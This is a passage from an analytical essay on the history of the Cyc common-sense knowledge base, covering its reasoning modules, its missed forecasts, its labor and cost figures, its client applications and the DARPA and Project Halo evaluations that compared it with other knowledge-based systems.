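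Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show why a common-sense program needs more than three-part statements. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and most have different mothers. First-order logic can express the difference by changing the order of "every" and "there is".

This extra power makes complete reasoning, in which the program finds every conclusion that follows from its statements, much harder. In the simplest logic, a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, although it may take a very long time. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for first-order logic. If a conclusion follows, a program can eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the program may search forever. In full higher-order logic, any proof system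 that a program could use leaves some valid conclusions without a proof.

In practice, a designer who wants speed has to give up some expressiveness or completeness. Tambe and colleagues gave up expressiveness, as do most builders of knowledge graphs. Lenat's team wanted to write down anything a person could say in English, so they gave up completeness.

In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples of general reasoning, a program must work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has six pieces of common sense, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. It starts from the assumption that the person isn't smiling, then combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, in under ten steps.

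Counting the situation and the assumption, the program starts with eight statements, which form 28 pairs. Ten million statements form 50 trillion pairs. With an index, the program can skip most of them, such as a fact about oaks paired with a fact about smiling, because they can't be combined. An index helps less with general rules, which combine with a great many other statements, and Cyc consists largely of general rules.

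### Cyc's reasoning modules

Cyc's solution was to store its knowledge in more than one form. The team writes each assertion in an expressive logical language, and Cyc translates it into other forms that special-purpose programs can use quickly. Lenat and Marcus call these programs heuristic-level modules.

One module handles relations that pass along a chain, such as being located inside something. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to work through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The module computes and stores all the indirect links in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. This takes more memory, since a chain of 13 places has 12 direct links but 78 pairs. Other modules are much narrower, such as one that applies the quadratic formula and another that balances chemical equations.

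When Cyc gets a question, it identifies the modules that could make progress and runs the most efficient one. The result may create smaller questions, which Cyc handles the same way. Cyc also limits how long each module can run, and it can ignore contexts irrelevant to the question.

Cyc had 20 of these modules by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2021. The general prover remained available as a last resort until around 2013, when Lenat's team switched it off. They had noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and then found that this had been happening for decades. According to Lenat, the only effect of switching it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

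The prover might have answered some of the queries that timed out if it had been given hours or days, but it was too slow to be useful. Without it, Cyc can hold every statement needed to answer a question and still fail because no combination of modules can connect them, and adding more statements wouldn't necessarily help.

It's hard to tell how well the modules work overall. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds but is often still not fast enough. Nearly all such reports about its speed come from people connected with Cycorp, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as a closed, proprietary and complex system. Outsiders have had few chances to time it, although Project Halo, a trial using chemistry exam questions, recorded running times. The most informative test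 would be to run the same questions on Cyc at several sizes, with and without the modules its builders added as it grew.

### Were known methods enough?

Lenat's team dealt with slow searches much as he and Feigenbaum had planned, by learning from people how to avoid them. When Cyc gave the right answers too slowly in a new application, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. But the team often added the experts' shortcuts as new modules, with their own algorithms and sometimes their own notation, rather than as new assertions.

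The claim that known methods were sufficient can still be true if it means only that Cyc didn't need a single brilliant new control method. The quadratic formula is ancient, and precomputing the links in a chain is a standard programming technique. Some of Cyc's control also consists of written rules, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 90 percent of its time running modules, 9 percent applying rules about whether to change tactics, and 1 percent applying rules about whether to change its whole strategy.

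The claim fails in the sense that mattered most for the prediction that builders could concentrate on adding knowledge. Cycorp lists slow reasoning among about 150 bottlenecks and missing technologies that held back early expert systems, and calls its solutions breakthroughs. Lenat and Marcus also write that the team fell into the trap of looking for a fast, general way to reason in Cyc's language, a method that "probably doesn't exist".

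The number of reasoning modules in Cyc seems to have grown roughly in proportion to its knowledge base. In 1989, Cyc had about half a million entries and 20 modules, or one module for every 25,000 entries. In 2021, it had more than 25 million rules and assertions and over 1,100 modules, or about one for every 23,000. Two data points are too few to establish a general relationship, and Cyc's builders changed how they counted its contents between those years. But these figures don't suggest that a larger base needed proportionally fewer new methods of reasoning.

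Slow reasoning would limit Cyc's growth even if it learned to read well. Cyc could add a million correct statements about an unfamiliar subject overnight and still reason about them too slowly to be useful. Unless it could also invent its own shortcuts, someone at Cycorp would have to find an expert, work out which steps the expert skips, and write another module.

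## Cyc's forecasts and results, 1984 to 2026

Cyc is the closest thing to a full trial of Lenat and Feigenbaum's prediction. Its builders added hand-written knowledge for four decades and repeatedly gave dates by which they expected the program to start learning for itself. Those dates are fairly easy to compare with what happened, but the gap is harder to explain because Cycorp published few figures and very few test results.

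### From encyclopedia articles to what they leave out

In their 1985 plan, Lenat and his colleagues proposed encoding a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They expected its 30,000 articles to fall into about 400 types. Two articles belonged to the same type if someone could easily produce the second by copying and editing the first, as with lions and tigers but not cheese and cheesemaking. The researchers would encode one article of each type, and a larger, lightly trained staff would then encode the rest.

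The Cyc team began with an article on coke, the hard, gray, porous fuel that remains after heating coal without air. They put the stated facts into a frame and tried to answer questions from it. This showed that "hard" was wrong without a point of comparison, since coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel, so they recorded its hardness relative to other solid fuels. Next they moved facts that applied more widely to more general frames. Then they listed what the writer had assumed readers would know, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke and that a fuel usually gets used up. The article didn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke. The team was surprised by how often the missing knowledge concerned money and human motives.

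The last step was to find the knowledge that connects one sentence to the next. John McCarthy gave the example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To infer this, a program has to know that people react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people travels, and that enemies take an interest in each other. A reader would not assume that Wellington had heard of the death of Napoleon's barber. The team then asked why people pass on news at all, and eventually wrote a hierarchy of human goals that ranged from survival to curiosity and vengeance.

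Even explicit statements took a lot of work. The researchers found six possible meanings for the claim that grebes have small wings, and they gave each meaning its own kind of slot. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

The researchers assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 one-paragraph articles would take 150 person-years. In the fall of 1985, each article still required dozens of new common-sense frames, but the researchers guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only one new frame for every ten articles.

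The researchers also wrote down what would count as failure. If they couldn't represent an article of each type after a few years, they would rethink the entire project. They were less strict about whether Cyc improved other programs. If expert systems connected to Cyc got no better, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and the researchers might have to wait until it neared its final size.

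Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, an essay based on archival research, reports that by 1990 the team had decided to concentrate instead on what encyclopedias leave unsaid. Lenat described this as going from the black ink to the white space around it. The change made sense, since other programs lacked this unstated knowledge. But it also made progress harder to measure, because the text of an encyclopedia is finite and nobody has a list of everything it takes for granted.

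### Events, exceptions and contexts

The move from frames to logic also changed how the team described events. A program might store "John gave Mary a book" as a relation with three places, for the giver, the receiver and the gift. Adding a place for the date, the location or John's mood would mean revising every statement that uses the relation. Cyc instead creates an object for the event and attaches a separate statement for each fact, such as John being the giver. Someone can then add the date later without changing the other statements. The idea came from the philosopher Donald Davidson.

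According to Liu, a large rewrite around 1990 to change languages undid some of the team's earlier work, and the million assertions that Cyc held in 1995 included material that people had re-entered by hand. McCarthy had worried about this problem when he asked whether new kinds of knowledge would force builders to start over.

The team also gave up numerical certainties like those in Mycin. Originally, every assertion carried a number for how likely it was to be true. Lenat wrote in 1995 that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, since any two numbers can be compared whether or not anyone intended the comparison. In the new scheme, most assertions were true by default. Where it mattered, someone could add that one assertion was less likely than another. The program then collected arguments for and against a conclusion and compared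 them.

Contexts were a later addition too. At first, the builders put everything into one pool, so they had to write each assertion to be true almost everywhere. With contexts, they could write that you can see other people's noses without mentioning light, because the context assumed there was enough of it. When Cyc brings an assertion from one context into another, it also has to bring any of the first context's assumptions that the second lacks. A knowledge base organized this way can include a small child's idea of physics, or a story about vampires, without damaging its ordinary knowledge. Lenat compared contexts to the plates in a suit of armor, which are rigid individually but flexible together.

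Choosing a context for each new assertion took time. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and more than 20,000 by 2010, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Liu quotes a 2010 study by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who found that the choice could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. At three minutes each, filing a million assertions would take 25 person-years. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected the speed of hand entry to stay nearly constant as the base grew, but as Cyc grew, people had more contexts to consider for each assertion.

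Cyc's builders often discovered a gap in the knowledge base only when the program drew a silly conclusion. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone melted it. The knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Such mistakes were usually easy to correct once someone noticed them.

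### From consortium to company

Lenat needed more money and staff than a university could offer. In 1982, American technology companies had founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) because they feared Japanese competition. Stanford Magazine lists Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard among the participants. The companies had money for long-term research, and in 1984 Lenat moved to MCC in Austin to start Cyc.

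Ten years later, the project left the consortium and became a separate company, Cycorp. It supported itself with contracts from government agencies and businesses, and published much less. In 2005, Lenat said about half its revenue since 1996 had come from the US government. He estimated that perhaps half its funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go, while the rest paid for work that clients wanted.

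In 2001, Cycorp began releasing OpenCyc, a free subset of Cyc's knowledge base, and it later offered researchers a larger version called ResearchCyc. It issued the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and stopped distributing it in 2017, explaining that people had confused the subset with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Liu also found that Cycorp had taken most of its tutorials and reference documents off the web between 2014 and 2016, as it turned to commercial work.

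These closures make it harder for outsiders to judge the prediction. With ResearchCyc, they could have checked how many of the program's failures came from missing statements, at least for the knowledge it included, but now only Cycorp can do that.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The 1985, 1990 and 1995 forecasts below come from papers by Lenat and his colleagues. In the abstract of their 1990 midterm report, Lenat and Guha say they will present an argument for how and why the project might conclude within five years. The 2016 statement comes from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Liu collected the others from interviews and news reports.

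| Date | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode most of a desk encyclopedia in about ten years | The team switched to knowledge that encyclopedias leave out |
| 1990 | The project might conclude by about 1995 | Hand entry continued after 1995 |
| 1991 | Reading becomes easier than hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 | Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions in 1995 |
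| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2005, widespread use of a much larger Cyc was still up to two decades away |
| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | Cyc had not become one by 2025 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | Cyc had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2016 | General knowledge is largely done, and most of what remains is specialist | In 2023, people still checked each new assertion by hand |

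The 2001 forecast relied on internet users, whom Lenat expected to add 10 million assertions in 2002 and more each year after that. Cycorp later set up an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but Liu found no figures for how much it contributed.

The expected date kept getting later. In 1990, the project was expected to end in about five years. In 1995, Lenat was hopeful about the next ten years, and in 2001 he again expected the decisive growth to come within about a decade. Several deadlines passed without the team reporting that the machine's share of the work was approaching the staff's. This counts more against the underlying idea than a single missed deadline would, since large engineering projects are often late.

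The size at which this was supposed to happen also changed. The 1991 figure was 10 million facts. Around 1990, when the team counted a million assertions, it estimated that Cyc held 0.1 percent of common sense and would need between 10 and 50 percent, which implies a threshold between 100 million and 500 million assertions. In 2015, when Cyc had about 15 million assertions, Lenat said that the supply of knowledge needed for learning was 95 percent complete. If he meant a share of assertions, the threshold was just under 16 million.

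Cyc has since grown to about 30 million assertions. It passed the two lower figures without starting to grow by itself, so they were wrong, at least for Cyc's methods of reading and reasoning. It has reached less than a third of the lowest figure implied by the 1990 estimate. These results therefore don't rule out a threshold above 100 million, but Lenat had stopped placing it that high by the time he called Cyc nearly ready.

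Lenat's 2016 claim was modest. He gave "the doneness of Cyc" as one reason why a new company, Lucid, was selling the technology, and added that there was still work to do, mostly in specialist fields like finance or oncology. A general knowledge base can be complete enough to sell without being able to learn. But in the original plan, the next stage was supposed to begin once most of the hand entry was finished. By Lenat's own account the hand entry was nearly finished, and people still had to supply or approve new knowledge.

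### How much labor it took

The published plans greatly underestimated the work. The 1985 figure of 150 person-years covered the staff who would enter articles, but not the researchers' slower preparatory work. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed 200 person-years. Some later accounts say Lenat made a much higher estimate in 1986: 250,000 rules and at least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that. That is at least a full working day per rule, while the 1987 budget allowed 24 minutes per frame. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the published plans are a safer guide to what the team expected at the time.

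The project had used about 100 person-years by 1995. The usual figure for the whole effort is about 2,000, ten times the 1987 estimate, although some accounts give only "well over 1,000".

Liu compiled a history of Cyc's size and cost from every talk, paper and news report that gave a figure. Cyc reached about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. The knowledge base doubled roughly every six years. Liu estimates that each assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015.

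The base could have doubled every six years because the machine was adding to it, as Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted, or because the staff grew. The earlier formula gives this rate if the machine adds about 12 percent of the base's size each year and hand entry is negligible. The number of assertions per person-year helps to distinguish the two explanations.

| Date | Assertions | Person-years so far | Assertions per person-year |
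|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | About 600 | 2,500 |
| 2017 | 24.5 million | About 2,000 | 12,000 |

The estimate of 600 person-years assumes that the $60 million spent on the project by 2002 paid for labor at Liu's rate of $100,000 per person-year. Between 1995 and 2017, the knowledge base grew about 24-fold and the labor spent on it grew 20-fold. If Cyc had been taking over the work, assertions per person-year should have risen steeply, but they rose by about a fifth over the whole period.

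This is strong evidence against a crossover, but the figures are rough. Cycorp's staff also wrote reasoning modules and worked on clients' projects, so an increase in that work could hide a rise in the productivity of knowledge entry. The totals also grew unevenly, from about 15 million assertions in 2015 to 24.5 million in 2017 and a little over 25 million in 2021. Neither steady manual entry nor accelerating growth explains this pattern well. Cycorp may have added material in bulk or changed what it counted.

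### What an assertion cost

Liu's falling cost per assertion seems to be better evidence for self-sustaining growth, but the two rates don't match the project's total spending. At $5 each, the 30 million assertions would have cost $150 million rather than $200 million, and less if millions of them cost $0.70. The rates must leave out some of the spending or rely on counts that Cycorp made in different ways.

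The $5 and $0.70 figures also imply very different kinds of work. If a person-year is 2,000 hours and costs $100,000, an hour costs $50, so $5 pays for six minutes and $0.70 for about 50 seconds. Lenat's team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to get the knowledge from someone beforehand and to test and debug the result. At that speed, one person completes 1,500 rules a year, at about $67 each, and a million rules take 667 person-years. If all 2,000 person-years were spent only on rules, they would produce 3 million.

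Most of Cyc's 30 million assertions can't have been rules that took 80 minutes each. Many must have been simple facts, or statements that people copied or generated from a pattern. These are much faster to enter. In one Cyc application, an intelligence analyst with a little training could use forms to enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which is close to the rate that $0.70 implies.

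The fall in cost may reflect a change in what people were entering. Liu suggests that after 2015 most new assertions came from commercial projects, where staff could formalize business rules a client had already written down. This is easier than working out what everyone knows about liquids or promises. Liu adds that workers in most industries get faster with practice, and considers a sevenfold improvement over 30 years unimpressive.

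Common-sense rules took 80 minutes each to write, two-thirds as long as the later rules of the expert system SACON, which had taken about two hours. That was still far too slow for the 1987 budget. A knowledge base large enough to reuse its own content in almost every new entry should have cut the time much further.

### The Terrorism Knowledge Base and the Cleveland Clinic

Cycorp's known customers include intelligence agencies, banks, drug companies and an oil company. The company helped the search engine Lycos distinguish the meanings of search terms, and it probably helped a drug maker manage a thesaurus of chemicals and medical terms. Liu found detailed accounts of only two applications.

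The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks in over 200,000 assertions. An analyst typed a question in fairly formal English, and Cyc used keywords and familiar sentence patterns to suggest fragments of a query in its own language. The analyst clicked on the fragments that matched the intended meaning, and Cyc combined them, searched for answers and displayed the reasoning behind each one. For example, an analyst could ask which terrorists were capable of learning to make which biological agents. One answer was a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

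Answering that question takes more than a lookup, because no report is likely to list who could learn to make what. The program has to combine facts about a person's training with facts about what the task requires. General knowledge plausibly helps here, although the analyst still decided what the question meant.

Cyc's work on terrorism also produced a much-repeated success. According to a 2003 news report, Cyc predicted, six months before it happened, that someone might send anthrax through the mail. The same report describes a scenario Cyc developed in which al-Qaeda attacked Hoover Dam with 1,000 dolphins trained to carry explosives, the kind of mistake that broad common sense was supposed to prevent. Nobody published the number of scenarios Cyc generated, so there is no way to tell whether the anthrax prediction was better than chance.

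Beginning in 2007, Cyc helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies of heart surgery and related procedures. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a doctor asking for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. Cyc translated such requests into database queries and explained why each patient fit. Users chose among its interpretations of their requests, as they had in the terrorism project.

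Lenat later used this project as evidence that general knowledge carries over to new tasks. In a 2019 talk, he said that the clinic had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base. Ninety-five percent of the assertions that Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had already been in the knowledge base.

This is the most favorable figure in Cyc's record. A builder who started from nothing would presumably have had to write some of that 95 percent, so the existing base probably saved work, but the percentage doesn't show how much. Any medical question needs basic statements about time, people and parts of the body, and if each use counts, a few thousand of these could make up most of the total. A specialized program could include those few thousand and leave out the other 20-odd million. Comparing Cyc with a program that had the same medical assertions and only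 a small general vocabulary would settle the question, but neither Cycorp nor the clinic seems to have published such a comparison.

The new material was also substantial, with nearly 20 times as many statements as XCON had rules. Adding it would have taken 80 person-years if every statement was a rule that took 80 minutes, but only about 1,200 hours if they were all simple facts entered at 100 an hour. Without knowing the mix, we can't tell whether the existing knowledge base made the job quick.

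Lucid's projects followed a similar pattern. In a test for insider trading, the system used an old organizational chart to infer that two people had once sat next to each other and therefore knew each other. This is a good, if modest, example of common sense helping with a specialist task. But Lucid's chief executive said that for each new application, staff interviewed experts, read the client's documents and added what they learned to Cyc, much as people had built earlier expert systems. At a 2018 meeting of the field's pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp called the company "the last surviving large expert system company".

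### The missing evaluations

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who favored explicit knowledge and reasoning, reviewed the field of common-sense reasoning in 2015. They found it very difficult for an outsider to determine what Cyc had accomplished. Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities or limits, and several organizations had tested it but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not tell what fraction of Cyc concerned common sense rather than specialist subjects such as medical records, and they found few published examples of it reasoning about everyday matters.

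The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis observed in 2016 that Domingos saw little value in any knowledge-based method, but that many researchers in knowledge representation held a similar opinion of Cyc. To remedy this, Davis suggested that Cyc's builders choose their own task and show the system doing it impressively.

This proposal answers one of the better defenses of Cyc, that a poor score on a public test could reflect bad translation rather than bad reasoning. Most public tests use questions in ordinary English, and Cyc was weak at translating English into its own language. Cycorp could have avoided this problem by designing a test with questions already in Cyc's language, provided that someone else wrote them and Cyc's builders didn't see them beforehand.

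Lenat himself had also recommended testing whether a program could work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics could not resolve such cases, but that they were trivial for a program with a little knowledge about police and demonstrators. Researchers later assembled sets of similar sentences, known as Winograd schemas, and Lenat continued to cite them for decades. Liu found no published score for Cyc on any of these sets.

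Trade secrecy reasonably explains why some of Cyc's results were not published. Cycorp's clients included intelligence agencies and banks, which seldom want anyone to discuss their systems, and a private company has no duty to publish. But Cycorp would have had these reasons for secrecy however well Cyc worked, so they are no basis for assuming that the unpublished results were good.

Cycorp's survival is better evidence in its favor. Lenat said it had been profitable from the start, had never taken on debt and belonged almost entirely to its employees. By 2022 it could support itself on commercial customers alone. Few expert-system companies of the 1980s lasted nearly as long. Customers evidently found its services worth paying for, and some of them had the expertise to judge. As far as anyone can tell, they bought help with searching databases, combining records and advising staff. Guha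 and Lenat had described such tasks in 1993 as "mundane" short-term uses for Cyc.

People who say they are former employees have posted anonymous comments about the company on the discussion site Hacker News. Their accounts are unverified anecdotes. They praised the company's intellectual atmosphere and said it had solved hard problems in large-scale reasoning. One also wrote that much of Cyc's output on client projects came from algorithms that programmers had written for the purpose, sometimes the night before a demonstration, while Lenat believed that Cyc had derived the answers from general principles. Another suspected that some clients would have done better with a specialized program.

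If that account is accurate, it would explain how Lenat could sincerely credit Cyc with more general ability than it had. It would also make the Cleveland figure weaker evidence, because the number of assertions involved in an answer doesn't measure how much a special-purpose algorithm contributed.

### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died in 2023. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it himself. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus wrote that he did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for large language models, but he argued that machines still needed to represent and reason about common sense. He also argued that young researchers should understand what Lenat had tried to do, even if they disliked his approach.

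Cycorp was still advertising its technology when Liu published the essay in 2025. Liu asked Cycorp how large the knowledge base had become, what a new entry cost, who now led the company and whether anyone there had run Cyc on public tests. Cycorp did not reply. Liu's record of the knowledge base's size ends in 2022, so its state in 2026 is largely unknown outside the company.

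## Controlled tests of prior knowledge

Cycorp never published a comparison between Cyc and a program with a smaller knowledge base. Two outside funders came closest to making one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had its contractors measure how much of an existing knowledge base they could reuse. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode the same textbook pages and then gave their programs the same exam.

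### Reuse in DARPA's crisis questions

In *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) complained that builders started every knowledge base from scratch, even in fields others had already encoded. They expected the duplicated work to become prohibitively expensive as systems grew. DARPA took up the problem in its $34 million High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which ran from 1997 to 1999 and aimed to let developers quickly build knowledge bases of about a million rules, assertions or frames. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a jump in ability at roughly that size.

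One of the program's test problems was about international crises. A typical question was what risks Iran could expect if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia, and an acceptable answer was that other countries might impose sanctions. Teknowledge led one team, and the defense contractor SAIC led the other. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, describe how the first year's test worked:

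1. The organizers gave the teams a crisis scenario months in advance and sample questions several weeks in advance.
2. They released 110 new questions and tested both systems immediately.
3. The teams had four days to improve their systems. They then took the same questions again, along with a fresh batch of similar ones.
4. The organizers widened the scenario, gave the teams several days to enter more knowledge, and repeated the process with two more batches.

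This was a good design because the teams couldn't prepare for the particular questions in each fresh batch. The wider scenario mainly measured how quickly a team could extend its system. It was a weaker test of whether the system could work outside its task, because people had time to enter knowledge about the new material before the questions arrived.

Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) used the first year of the program to study the question in their title, *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* They measured the reuse rate as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of terms a task needs and *k* is the number of those terms already in a knowledge base. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much of it people used.

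SRI International, a research institute on SAIC's team, applied the same measure to its own work over both years. Its engineers started from an upper ontology, a set of about 3,000 very general terms that came largely from Cyc. The table shows what share of the terms in SRI's final knowledge base were also in each of three earlier ones, with separate columns for the kinds of statement that used the terms.

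| Earlier knowledge base | Category statements | Rules | Other general statements | Single facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper ontology | 22% | 29% | 13% | 12% | 16% |
| SRI's base after one year | 18% | 33% | 19% | 22% | 21% |
| SRI's base just before the final test | 49% | 78% | 39% | 62% | 62% |

The text of the SRI report gives the overall rates as roughly 15, 35 and 80 percent, but the report's table gives different figures for the two later bases. The text and table both show that about one term in six was reused from the upper ontology.

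Most of the terms SRI reused were very general. The upper ontology had everything the engineers needed for time and for routes such as pipelines. It had terms for weapons and for one country bordering another, but none for ballistic missiles or "eastern". SRI defined a risk using the ontology's terms for one event causing another and for someone being harmed by an action. The upper ontology contained no rules, so the 29 percent in the rules column refers to the vocabulary of rules that SRI's engineers wrote themselves.

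Size was a poor guide to how useful a knowledge base would be. SRI's first-year base, with 5,943 assertions, supplied more of the reused terms than the upper ontology, which had 16,434. Unlike the upper ontology, it covered the same subject as the final base. This is some evidence against the idea that a large store of knowledge from distant fields will be useful almost anywhere, although reusing a term is much simpler than drawing an analogy.

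A reuse rate also depends on which statements count as prior knowledge. For the statements SRI's program used to answer the final questions, the rate was 8 percent counting only those from the upper ontology, and 71 percent counting all those in the base just before the test. Lenat's claim that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used for the Cleveland Clinic were already in its knowledge base is hard to interpret for the same reason.

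SRI's knowledge base grew from about 3,000 assertions before the first test to 7,000 at the end of the first year and 30,000 at the end of the second. The larger increase in the second year has more ordinary explanations than accelerating growth. SRI drew on a merged knowledge base at the start of that year, which included the work of two Stanford groups. The engineers also wrote templates, because they had noticed that many questions needed rules of the same form. For example, someone with little training could enter a single line linking economic sanctions to an interest in deterring threats, and a program could expand it into full rules. Templates save a lot of labor, but a person still has to supply each line.

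The SRI study shows that reuse is possible, which was its main purpose. It doesn't show how much time reuse saved, because nobody built the same knowledge base from scratch for comparison. SRI also tested only the top layer of Cyc, leaving out the rules in the larger portion that DARPA's contractors received, so the study could not have detected any benefit from those rules.

### The work of reusing someone else's knowledge

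*Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) divides SRI's reuse into five steps: translating, understanding, slicing, reformulating and merging. Translating the upper ontology into SRI's own language was easy and took little of the total time. Understanding it required documentation and a graphical browser, which the engineers used throughout the project to look for existing concepts and decide where new ones belonged.

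Slicing means extracting the part of an ontology that a project needs. SRI's method starts with a list of terms chosen for the task. For each relation on the list, a program adds the categories of thing the relation can apply to. For each category, it adds the broader categories it belongs to, and it repeats this until there is nothing new to add. If the list includes "performed by", for example, the slice must also include actions, the agents who perform them, and the broader categories they belong to. The first slice, which SRI made by a cruder method, kept 446 of the upper ontology's 16,434 assertions, and the last kept 2,544, or about 15 percent.

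Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for a very large knowledge base partly because builders can't tell in advance which portion will be relevant. SRI's engineers were able to tell, at least for this task. They revised their list of terms as they worked, and found that they needed to recompute the slice only every six months. They thought agreeing on the rest of the ontology would have wasted effort.

Reformulating means rewriting a statement so that a particular inference engine can use it well. Cyc's ontology treated "mother" as a relation between two people, which by itself leaves open whether someone has one mother, several or none. SRI turned it into a function, which always gives exactly one mother. The change sometimes shortened proofs and sometimes enlarged searches, and SRI couldn't say whether it helped overall.

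Merging took the most judgment. SRI and one of the Stanford groups had different ways to state that someone supported a terrorist attack. One was to create a special category of action called "supporting a terrorist attack". The other was to give every action a slot called "supports" and put the attack in it. A person can see that these mean the same thing, but an inference engine treats them as unrelated unless someone adds a rule connecting them. The two groups met and chose the slot.

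Such differences would seriously hinder a knowledge base meant to grow without help, because it could import many statements and still fail to combine them with its own. SRI also found that engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even when the difference doesn't benefit the system. Stuart Aitken (1998), who extended the same upper ontology for another team in the program, thought it needed reorganizing. He argued that people can reuse such an ontology only if its builders document the reasons for their design.

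### Letting specialists enter knowledge

All of this work still needed engineers trained in logic. In 2000, DARPA began a follow-on program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, to let specialists enter their knowledge themselves. *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004) describes Cycorp's contribution, a set of tools built on Cyc. The tools were tested each year on a different subject: molecular biology, rules for criticizing military plans, and terrain analysis.

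These tools used Cyc's existing knowledge much as Lenat and Feigenbaum had hoped. One prompted the specialist for information about a new concept. Another suggested a more precise term when the specialist chose a vague one. When Cyc rejected a statement as badly formed, a third could propose an additional statement that would make it acceptable.

But the specialists' entries still needed repairs. For the terrain test, the final system required merging by hand, adding links between variables that the specialists had left out, rewriting queries that did not work, and adding some rules. Specialists also confused kinds of things with individual things, as someone might by entering a fact about bridges in general as if it were about one bridge. One of the lessons Matthews lists is to avoid subtle distinctions, but this is difficult in a system whose reasoning depends on them.

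The program is better evidence about the tools than about the size of the knowledge base. To test whether a larger base speeds up knowledge entry, researchers would have to give similar specialists the same tools with different amounts of Cyc's knowledge and record the hours they spent on each usable statement.

### Three teams and one chemistry exam

Vulcan began Project Halo in 2002 with the long-term aim of building a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions across much of science and explain its answers. It first ran a six-month pilot to find out what existing methods could do, and hired Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a team led by SRI.

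Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then locked the three systems on identical servers and released an exam of 100 new questions, modeled on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam that American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own logical languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. Three chemistry professors marked 168 parts of the exam, giving each part separate scores for correctness and explanation.

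The teams started with different amounts of knowledge. Ontoprise started with none, and SRI had a small library of general concepts, such as quantities and units of measurement. Cycorp used the 6,000 concepts in OpenCyc and another 8,000 from the full version of Cyc, then added 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either of the others. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) gives the overall scores.

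| Team | Correct answers | Explanations | Running time in the exam | Running time after later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | About 5 hours | 30 to 38 minutes |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | About 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | Over 12 hours | About 27 hours |

Cycorp's system crashed during the exam because of a memory fault, then ran until its time was up. This may be why the improved version took longer. The size of its knowledge base accounted for some of the difference in speed.

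### Whether Cycorp gained from its larger base

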